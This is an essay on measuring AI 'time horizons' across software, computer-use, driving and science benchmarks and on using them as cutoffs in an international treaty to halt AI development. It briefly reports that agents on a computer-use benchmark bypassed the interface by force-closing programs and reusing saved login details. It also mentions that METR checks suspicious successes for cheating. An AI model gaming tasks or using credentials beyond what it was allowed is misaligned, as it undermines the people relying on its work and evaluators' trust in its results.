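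The revision to the test would have changed forecasts of when a trigger would take effect, even though the models were the same. In January 2026 the best horizon was about five hours, so a 40-hour cutoff was three doublings away. That is 495 days at the old rate and 393 at the new one, so governments planning for a halt would have had over three months less to prepare.

The change of about a fifth is more than twice as large as any ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human baselines. The trend is robust to changes in how long people took on a given set of tasks, but much less robust to changes in which tasks are included.

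### Running out of long tasks

The best models reached the limits of TH1.1 within a few weeks of its release. The last results on TH1 had already shown signs of this problem. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon stretched to more than 20 hours. METR said it did not believe the upper end reflected the model's real ability, but the suite had too few long tasks to rule it out.

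In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The upper end was more than three times the length of the longest task in the suite, so the suite had no tasks long enough to test it directly. On 3 March, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Under a 14-hour cutoff, the model would have triggered a halt in February and been cleared in March, although neither it nor the tasks had changed.

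METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that winter, describes the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated" and says that stronger models will need even longer tasks. Cotra finds it "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in Opus 4.6's range because the suite has so few long tasks, and the completion times for many of them are guesses.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current task suite. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian treat Mythos as the last point on the chart. METR's next major update came in November.

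At the pace METR later reported, horizons would have more than tripled in those six months. A treaty body relying on the suite would have had no reliable measurements during that time, just as models were passing several possible cutoffs. It could have ruled that any model too strong to measure exceeded the cutoff, but that would have made the effective cutoff 16 hours even if negotiators had chosen a higher one.

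Saturation doesn't explain all the gaps in METR's results. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and sometimes skips a release. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, since the team has to set up the agent, run it six times on every task, repair tasks and software that break, and have several people check suspicious successes for cheating. A voluntary research programme can work this way, but an inspectorate would need the funds and the legal right to test every frontier model, including those that a company uses only internally.

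### The November 2026 update

METR responded to saturation with TH2, which has longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

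These two figures have already become mixed up with older ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months. TH1 gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Estimates of about four months, such as TH1.1's 131 days for models since 2023, cover shorter and more recent periods. The 27 hours are a little over three eight-hour days. Rounding them up to a 40-hour working week, an easy mistake, overstates them by almost half, or about two months of progress at the current rate.

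The 27 hours is not directly comparable with earlier results. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, so a direct comparison would suggest that horizons only slightly more than doubled in nine months, a sharp slowdown. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 12 hours would have grown to about 68. The most likely explanation is that an hour of human work in TH2 is harder for AI than an hour in TH1.1. But Opus 4.6's interval was so wide that its true horizon could have been close to five hours, and the same growth from there would give about 30 hours, close to METR's result. Without results for the same models on both suites, it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from error in the February estimate.

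Cotra's forecasts show how much depends on this. In January 2026 she predicted a best time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Her January forecast turned out to be close to the November figure, which was measured on TH2, but it may have been too low for the progress TH1.1 would have measured.

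TH2 also has measurement problems. According to Newsroom America, it includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR thought that one in five of its estimates for TH1.1 was wrong by more than a factor of four. If the TH2 estimates are no better, the horizons of the strongest models could easily be off by several hours. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A human score is no longer a useful pass mark on these tasks, because most new models clear it. Kinniment and colleagues' update includes more open-ended research tasks, but the 27-hour figure does not cover them.

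Even with these reservations, the new numbers bring forward the dates in METR's first forecast. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated to a horizon of 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, which is roughly how long a new employee takes to become worth their salary. Their central estimate was mid-2029, though they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 implied 2027 or even late 2026. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes a little over two and a half doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027.

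The 2025 paper associated time horizons of tens of hours with substantial automation of AI research, and AI has already reached that level if the TH2 figure is taken at face value. Newsroom America mentions some independent evidence of such an effect, another METR study from November, published with heavy redactions, which suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A treaty drafter who wanted to stop before that point and chose a cutoff of 20 hours of software work because it sounded safe would have set it too high.

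### Growth on different software tasks

Some software tasks outside METR's suites also have published horizons. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs on which they doubled about twice as fast as on METR's tasks, also differ in length from METR's, by more for some models than for others. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of over six minutes on METR's tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. o1 had a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes compared with 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

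Kwa and colleagues tested their explanation, that annotators underestimated how long easy bugs take to fix, by asking people to fix four bugs from the under-15-minute category. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two bugs from the one-to-four-hour category took between two and three hours each, as expected. These times fit the explanation, though six bugs is a very small sample.

Bad estimates cannot explain every difference. In early 2026, horizons calculated from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's, although they were doubling at a similar rate, about every five months. A 40-hour cutoff on WeirdML would then have corresponded to about ten hours on METR's tasks, even though both suites test code that a program can check.

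The next table shows what each published rate would mean for a treaty with a 40-hour cutoff if the best model had a five-hour time horizon.

| Tasks and models | Doubling time | Time from 5 to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 621 days |
| HCAST and RE-Bench only, 2023–2025 | 172 days | 516 days |
| TH1, models since 2023 | 165 days | 495 days |
| TH1, 2024 models | 143 days | 429 days |
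| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 393 days |
| METR's November 2026 update | about 110 days | about 330 days |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023–2024 | about 70 days | about 210 days |

Some of the spread comes from real acceleration, since the rows cover different years. Two comparisons hold the period roughly constant. Between TH1 and TH1.1, for models since 2023, the choice of tasks moves the halt by 102 days. Between TH1 and SWE-bench Verified, for 2024, it moves the halt by about seven months.

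A treaty that said only "software tasks" would leave all of this open. Naming one suite and its version would settle it for a while, but TH1.1 was nearly saturated within weeks of its release, so the parties would soon have to replace the suite. They could not convert the old cutoff using a fixed ratio, because the ratio between time horizons on SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks was nearly eight to one for Claude 3 Opus and less than one to one for o1. The treaty body would have to run the latest models on the old and new suites while both could still measure them, and then choose a new number of hours when every government already knew which number would halt its own companies.

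## Computer use and driving

Published horizons differ by as much as eightfold between software benchmarks, and the differences are larger for tasks outside software. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, describes an extreme example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, in which a similar calculation for chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or even days. This calculation depends on a speculative conversion of chess strength into thinking time, but a treaty with a cutoff in chess hours might have halted AI development three decades ago.

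METR's July 2025 study of nine existing benchmarks included tests of computer use and driving. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading agents and some evidence of how long the tasks take people. If a benchmark broke its results down by task or difficulty, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. Otherwise, it assumed a slope of 0.6. On METR's own suite, this shortcut came within a factor of two of the full method, and usually within 25%.

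METR corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and on some benchmarks it lengthened the human times to account for people who failed. People completed 72.36% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, so METR divided the OSWorld times by 0.7236, and a two-minute task counted as 2.8 minutes. It did not lengthen the times for its own software tasks, which may make software horizons look a little short by comparison.

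| Benchmark | Source of human times | METR's finding in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | Mostly timed attempts by professionals | About 100 minutes, doubling about every 4 months |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | One researcher's typical times on similar problems | 50–200 minutes, doubling every 2–6 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | Two expert timings per question | 50–200 minutes, doubling every 2–6 months |
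| MATH (contest problems) | One researcher's attempts at 28 problems | 50–200 minutes, doubling every 2–6 months |
| Mock AIME (a harder mathematics contest) | Estimated shares of a three-hour exam | 50–200 minutes, doubling about every 3 months |
| OSWorld (desktop computer use) | Lengths of demonstrations | 40–100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Times in the benchmark's public records | 40–100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
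| Tesla's self-driving software | Distance between driver interventions, at assumed speeds | Doubling about every 20 months |

Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons, or 1 to 2.5 minutes when the software horizon is 100 minutes. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. That is consistent with a fiftyfold gap, since closing one takes between five and six doublings, or almost two years at four months each. Video questions had no usable horizon. Growth was not clearly slowing in any of the fields.

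### Why computer use scored so low

OSWorld's tasks are short and simple. Examples from the research group Epoch AI include adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file, a plain-text table. Ho puts the median human time at about 112 seconds. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks in the original 2024 evaluation. Ho reports that the best agent completed 42.5% by May 2025.

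A rough version of METR's calculation shows that the assumed slope makes little difference here. If every OSWorld task takes the median time, about 155 seconds after the correction for human failures, a score of 42.5% gives a horizon of about 110 seconds with a slope of 0.6. A slope of 0.25 would give about 70 seconds and a slope of 1 about 125. The effect is small because the score is close to 50%, where the horizon equals the length of the tasks whatever the slope. Agents in early 2025 did fail more than half of these roughly two-minute tasks.

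The growth rate is much less certain. A rise from 12.24% to 42.5% means 2.8 doublings of the time horizon if the slope is 0.6, but almost seven if it is 0.25. METR could not determine which slope was more accurate without task-by-task data, so its finding that computer use was growing at a similar rate to software depended on an assumption about the slope.

OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often wrote a sensible plan and then missed the button. METR suggested that poor tools for controlling the screen might explain the short horizon. If so, the gap was weak evidence about the agents' ability to plan and carry out work, and better clicking tools could have closed much of it within months. But an attempt can include a missed click and still fail for another reason. Agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a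 web page's structure as text and had less need to aim at a point on the screen.

Later results support a mixed explanation. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click in professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for that model, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As clicking has improved, other weaknesses have come to matter more. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and failure to check results were more common causes than errors in clicking or reading the screen. But Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, which scores more than 2,800 intermediate steps, still lists clicking errors among the ways current models fail.

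Qian also found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, mostly because the scoring program had rejected a valid solution. If the same share of OSWorld's failures in May 2025 had been successes, the horizon would have been about 50% longer. That error is significant for a treaty but far too small to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap. Qian did not audit attempts marked as successes, some of which may have been failures.

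### The short tasks are nearly solved

Ho's forecast that OSWorld scores would pass 85% by the end of 2025 was probably a little early. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% in mid-2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows the best agent at 90.2% in August. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% using only the screen, with no separate way to run code. Both scores are well above the 72.36% that people achieved on the original tasks.

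Turning these scores into a new horizon would be a mistake, because the result depends heavily on the assumed slope. On the same rough calculation as before, a score of 86% gives a horizon of nine minutes with a slope of 1, 21 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and more than six hours with a slope of 0.25. An inspector with only the OSWorld-Verified score could not tell whether Fable 5 had passed a one-hour cutoff.

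Epoch AI found that one major update to OSWorld changed most of the task instructions and later updates changed about another 10%. About one task in ten also depends on live data from the internet, so it can become easier or harder when a website changes. Agents can complete much of OSWorld with little or no use of the graphical interface, for example by editing a file with code. If a treaty allowed this, its computer-use trigger would partly measure coding skill, but banning it would leave out a method that agents use in practice.

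### Longer work on a screen

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, introduced a successor to OSWorld with 108 tasks. They take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim that follows a written policy. It must find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover employee details from an old report. A new email can arrive partway through and change the claim, and the agent may need to ask the user about inconsistent evidence. The lab hosts its own copies of the 31 websites the tasks use, so the sites do not change between tests.

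The best result in June 2026 was by Claude Opus 4.8, which passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of the tasks. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. With partial credit for the checkpoints it passed, the model scored 54.8%. If a treaty drafter treated 54.8% as a success rate, the model would appear to have a time horizon of about two hours, although it failed to finish almost four-fifths of the tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* also gives full-completion rates by human time:

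| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Neither model came close to 50% success even on the shortest tasks, so their time horizons lay below most of the range that the benchmark covers. The results also do not follow METR's curve closely. GPT-5.5's odds of failure rose 1.6-fold between the first group and the third, whose tasks are at least twice as long. On METR's software tasks, the odds of failure rose 1.8-fold for a single doubling in length. Success then fell sharply on tasks of more than about two and a quarter hours. The groups are small, with six successes in the first and four in the third, so the true pattern could be smoother. The task lengths are also approximate,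 because each is the average midpoint of the time ranges that two annotators chose.

Tasks that are quick for people were often hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the models and 11.1% were easy, judged by the models' average partial scores. In one task, an advertisement drifts across a booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but by the time an agent has taken a screenshot and worked out where to click, the advertisement has moved. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the horizon trends in software apply only partly to general computer use. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering phones and several desktop systems, describes the same mismatch. People handle unexpected dialog boxes well but can be slow at repetitive data entry, while agents can be efficient on simple screens but struggle with crowded layouts and with confirming that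 a file has saved.

The agents also lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. These failures look less like a problem with tools. Better clicking would not fix them, and any job with many steps and changing information could expose them, whether or not it used a screen.

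Agents also avoided the screen when they could. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between code and the screen. In about a third of 216 attempts, the two models bypassed the visible interface, for instance by forcing a program to close or reusing saved login details. A treaty body would have to decide whether finishing the expense claim this way counts as success.

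### Whether the gap has closed

No estimate of the computer-use horizon newer than METR's is known, but Claude Opus 4.8's scores on the two generations of OSWorld allow a rough one. The model completed 83.5% of tasks on one, where the median task length is about two minutes, and 20.6% on the other, where it is 1.6 hours. METR notes that two benchmarks in the same field can give a rough slope, though with the serious drawback that their tasks may differ in more than length. The slope here is about 0.53, close to the 0.6 that METR assumed. The curve through the two scores crosses 50% at between 16 and 19 minutes, depending on whether the correction for human failures is applied to the short tasks.

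Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks in February, roughly 40 times as long. By this estimate, the gap in mid-2026 was still within the range METR had found a year earlier. Computer-use horizons had grown about tenfold since May 2025, doubling roughly every four months. METR had wondered whether a field with very short horizons would catch up or stagnate. By mid-2026, computer use had done neither, and its horizons had grown at about the pace METR measured.

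Progress since June has been rapid. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 first on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with a full-completion score of 44.33%, which implies a horizon of about 70 minutes. But it also lists the same model, at the same effort setting and with the same kind of tools, at 31.43%, which implies about 35 minutes. Steel.dev, which collects scores from several sources, warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. Some companies also use a subset that runs without internet access, and Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for one of its models. A one-hour cutoff would need to specify the release as well as the benchmark.

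The newest models do better still, but their published scores include partial credit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark, compared with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Version 2.1 may be easier, since OpenAI had reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline part of version 2.0. In a simulation of realistic delays, OpenAI's model took about 40 minutes per task, well under the human median for the full benchmark.

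These scores put a limit on how far computer use has caught up with software. METR's November update gave the best public models a software horizon of up to 27 hours. With a slope of 0.53, a model with the same horizon on screen tasks would fully complete about 90% of OSWorld 2.0. Fable 5.2 scores just under 90% even with partial credit, and its full-completion rate must be lower unless it received no partial credit on the tasks it failed to finish. The gap between the software and screen-task horizons has therefore probably not closed, although differences between versions leave some doubt. It may well be much smaller than in 2025, when software horizons were 40 to 100 times longer. A treaty should treat those ratios as out of date, because the newest models could now have screen-task horizons of several hours.

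### Driving and other physical tasks

METR calculated the self-driving horizon differently. Its data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two apps to show how far Teslas travel before the driver takes over. METR converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave the two equal weight. An hour's drive without an intervention counted as success on an hour-long task.

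If interventions happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving for time t without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time between them. The chance falls to 50% when t is m × ln 2, or about 0.69m, so a car that needs help once an hour on average has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. METR did not need to assume a slope for driving, because the time between failures is already a meaningful measure.

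The result reflects reliability more than difficulty. A long drive mostly repeats what a short one involves, whereas later steps in a long software project depend on earlier ones. A 50% success rate is also of little use for driving. By the same formula, a car with a 42-minute horizon at 50% has only a 36-second horizon at 99%.

Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about five and a half years, compared with a little over a year if horizons double every four months. This was the clearest exception to the fast growth METR found elsewhere, but the figure covers only one company's product. METR thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to calculate a horizon. Tesla drivers may also turn the system on only where they expect it to work, which would lengthen the measured horizon.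 A government that wanted a driving trigger would first have to require every company to record interventions in the same way.

Driving may be a poor guide to other physical tasks. METR's data also included RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with the length of demonstrations used as the human time. General-purpose models have since become much better at controlling robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by the group Grid Robotics, reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, such models matched or beat task-specific systems on many robotics benchmarks. Anthropic reports scores of 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test. These scores measure success but have no human times attached, so they do not give a time horizon. Grid Robotics also warns that evaluations of Astra on RoboDojo differ in what information they provide and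 how many actions they allow.

The human times in METR's benchmarks came from very different sources, so some of the spread in growth rates between fields may come from the data. A June 2026 study measured time horizons for models that answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning steps. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across its task categories, a much narrower spread than between Mock AIME and Tesla's cars. Even so, if two categories started with the same horizon and grew at those two rates, their horizons would differ by a factor of about three after three years.

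## Mathematical and scientific work

People finish screen tasks and car journeys every day, so a treaty body can at least time them. Scientific work is harder to measure in human hours. Exam questions are easy to time, but the best models now get most of them right. Nobody has solved the famous open problems, so there is no human completion time to use for them. A laboratory task that lasts a week may involve only a few hours of work.

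### Exam questions and contest problems

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has better data on how long humans take than many benchmarks, but question length stopped predicting success as models neared the top score. METR notes that the test is small and its questions cover a narrow range of lengths. Faulty questions may also contribute. If a model misses 20 of the 198 questions and 10 of those have wrong or disputed official answers, half its failures don't reflect how well it handles longer questions. METR suggested faulty questions as a possible reason why OpenAI's o3-mini had a long horizon but a very flat slope, and left this for future work.

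A treaty body that had only the headline scores could overestimate how fast time horizons are growing. When METR ignored the question-by-question results for GPQA and assumed a slope of 0.6, horizons appeared to grow faster than they did in the detailed data, because the real slope was flattening.

In contest mathematics, a task's measured length can depend heavily on who attempts it. The AIME, an American school competition, gives students three hours for 15 questions of increasing difficulty. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times rise by a constant factor from one question to the next, the first takes about five minutes and the last about 24. METR then divided each time by the chance of success, as it did for OSWorld. For a student who gets about ten questions right, it estimated that chance at 98% on the first question and 10% on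 the last. The last question therefore counts as about four hours, longer than the whole exam, but it would count as 26 minutes for a student with a 90% chance of solving it.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is much harder than the AIME. Its several hundred unpublished problems take expert mathematicians hours to days (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). METR would like human timings for it because models would take longer to reach the top score. Without those timings, "hours to days" is too vague for a cutoff. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of the problems in the hardest tier. By the end of that year, AI systems were solving problems designed for the best human experts, and Epoch AI turned to problems that nobody had solved.

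### Problems nobody had solved

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on its new Open Problems collection describes a pilot of 14 research problems in early 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think made little headway, and sometimes stopped after identifying a problem as open. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI later settled a 2019 conjecture that its two authors had tried and failed several times to prove.

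Solutions to much older problems followed later in the year. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which match in exactly half their positions. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that two mathematicians announced a stronger result on 20 November. The same day, one of them, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem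 in maths*.

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct.

It is hard to say how many hours of human work this task represents. The 167 years since Riemann are calendar time rather than hours worked. Adding up the hours of everyone who tried would count failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it sets the lengths of its own tasks. Under METR's AIME rule, a zero chance of human success would make the task infinitely long, so a single success would give an AI an infinite horizon.

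Timing a person on the problem now would not help much, because the person could consult the proof. Even the time needed to read it depends on who wrote it up. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's remark that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A working guide to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) has 265 pages and would take about 27 hours at the same speed, but it leaves thirteen of its steps unproved.

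For ordinary tasks that nobody completes, METR uses an expert's estimate. Epoch AI did something similar for its open problems, asking the mathematicians who proposed them how long the person best placed to solve each one would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. The shortest answer was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, a range of about 40 to 20,000 hours. The mathematicians generally warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. The estimates are also for the best specialist in the world, whereas METR's hours are mostly for outside contractors.

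Using only problems that people have solved would avoid guesswork but bias the suite. It would contain nothing beyond human reach, so it could not distinguish a model that matches the best mathematicians from one that far exceeds them. A model might also have trained on the published solutions or be able to search for them, which is why Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it.

Counting the problems AI has solved introduces the opposite bias. According to Torres, OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems OpenAI tried. The models succeeded about three-quarters of the time if it tried 500, but less than 4% of the time if it tried 10,000.

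Epoch AI avoids this by publishing its list in advance. The list had 50 problems by the end of July, but they are not a representative sample of mathematics. A computer program must be able to check each answer, so most problems ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, often in combinatorics or number theory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a program can confirm that an object has the required properties but cannot confirm that no such object exists. The Riemann hypothesis could have appeared on the list only as a request for a counterexample. Epoch AI excluded that request because mathematicians expected no counterexample to exist, so the most famous AI result of the year would not have counted.

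Some of the listed problems probably have no solution. Epoch AI roughly estimates their share at 10% or more and hopes it is below 40%. If it were 40%, a model would have to solve five-sixths of the remaining problems to succeed on half the list. Solved problems are removed from the list, so later models face a different test from earlier ones. Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores for individual models, so a 50% time horizon can't be calculated from its results.

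A horizon also measures what an AI can do alone, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page shows how hard it is to assign credit. In August, a team solved a problem about constructing a polynomial with a particular group of symmetries, and one member said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. Epoch AI first marked the problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for results where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. A treaty that counted only autonomous work could leave out the Riemann proof.

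### Working time and waiting time

Experiments raise a different problem, because people can complete them but spend much of the time waiting. A biologist might take an hour to prepare some cells, leave them to grow for four days and then spend two hours measuring them. The experiment takes about 100 hours from start to finish but only three hours of work. If a suite measured task length by elapsed time, an AI that carried out this simple experiment would be credited with a 100-hour task.

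A task horizon is measured in working time, so the right figure is three hours at most. It may be less if a technician does the physical work. If the AI only plans the experiment and interprets the result, which would take a person half an hour, it has replaced only half an hour of human work. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) describes Robin, an AI system that proposed a possible treatment for an eye disease through repeated rounds of laboratory work. The calendar time of such a project depends partly on how fast cells grow.

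Waiting probably doesn't make a task much harder, just as longer videos did not make questions much harder in METR's data. No known study has tested this for laboratory experiments, where a wait can make a mistake more serious.

Scientists also have to wait for programs to run. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), the agents had to estimate how long their programs would run and decide when to use a sample of the data or abandon a calculation. A person doing this work might start a program, leave for the night and spend ten minutes on the result the next morning. Anyone measuring a human baseline would have to record those ten minutes of work separately from the overnight wait.

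An agent's running time cannot be used in place of human hours. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of biological image analysis, the worst attempts took a median of 21 minutes, while the more successful ones took a median of ten. Koch and colleagues mention a software benchmark that gives agents two to ten hours for projects estimated to take experts 40 to 400 hours.

### Tests of scientific data analysis

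Many recent science benchmarks give times only for agents. *DeltaScience* (2026), for example, has 65 real scientific tasks, including some in organic and medicinal chemistry, and lists agent time limits, such as five hours. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents, found only a small set of benchmarks in any field that directly report human completion times, and argues that measuring horizons more widely will require more such benchmarks.

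GeneBench-Pro comes closest to having the human completion times needed to calculate a time horizon. Each of its 129 problems gives an agent a messy biological dataset, a brief description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. The agent must make three to 13 statistical decisions, each of which affects the next. Li and Ho (2026) simulated the data because real data often allow several defensible analyses. With simulated data, they could check that plausible but wrong methods gave clearly different answers. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems.

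The best standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 28.7% of the problems in June 2026, compared with 16.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.9% for the older GPT-5.2. Models often identified a warning sign in the data but did not adjust their analysis for it. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that reviewers estimated a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. Koch and colleagues give the benchmark authors' estimate as 10 to 40 hours. Both ranges are estimates for the whole job, made by people who did not time themselves doing it.

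METR's curve turns GPT-5.6 Sol's score into a rough horizon if every problem has the same length:

| Assumed human time per problem | Horizon if β = 0.25 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 48 minutes | 3.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 20 hours | 1.6 hours | 7 hours | 10.6 hours |
| 40 hours | 3.2 hours | 14 hours | 21 hours |

Under a ten-hour cutoff, the model would have triggered a halt in three of the nine cases. Determining which case is right would require timing people on the problems and adding shorter problems to measure the slope.

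BixBench3 uses real research instead. Koch and colleagues gave agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies, told them which methods to use, and compared 138 of their results with the published ones. Experts rated a sample of 25 results to decide how close a result had to be to preserve the original biological meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, matching an average of 48% of the results in each task. This figure measures individual results rather than whole studies, each of which required at least four results. The agents also did not have to choose the question or the method, which may be the hardest part of a scientist's job.

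Agents scored much lower on tasks with more data, averaging about 36% on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes and 10% on larger ones. A scientist who knows which commands to run may need little more working time for a larger file, so human hours could leave out much of this difficulty. The number of steps had a less regular effect. Agents matched 30% of the results that came directly from the raw data, 44% of those one step further on and 24% of those further on still.

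*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) gives clearer evidence that models do worse on steps that depend on earlier ones. It split 97 analyses into 662 requests, which the agent received one at a time, as it might from a supervising scientist. All 12 models scored lower on steps that relied on their earlier answers. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 0.57 out of 1, which rose to 0.67 when the agent was told that an answer was wrong and could try again. A treaty suite would need a rule about such feedback, since a working scientist would often provide it.

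Tests built on published studies also inherit the studies' mistakes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), which re-examined tasks from several science benchmarks, excluded four candidate tasks because the original data did not support the official answer. Two other tasks allowed a second defensible analysis. An agent could give a correct answer to such a task and be marked wrong, and a government whose company had narrowly passed a cutoff would have good grounds to dispute the result.

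### What a treaty could use now

Among scientific tasks, data analysis is the one for which a treaty body could most easily build a time horizon. It could use simulated datasets, which give each problem one correct answer, and record how long paid scientists take to solve the problems. Two attempts at each of fifty 30-hour problems would take 3,000 hours. At the $200 an hour that OpenAI assumes for expert labour, this would cost $600,000, which an international agency could afford. The suite would also need problems that take minutes or a few hours, and it would have to pass METR's slope test before anyone chose a cutoff. OpenAI thought that models might saturate GeneBench-Pro by the end of 2026, so the agency would soon need longer problems too.

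Exam questions could help place older models on the scale but would not be much use for a trigger. A mathematics index might work better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines contest problems with FrontierMath and estimates each question's difficulty from which models solve it, without using how long humans take. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The parties could choose a cutoff on this scale, but they would have to explain to their citizens what a score of 170 means.

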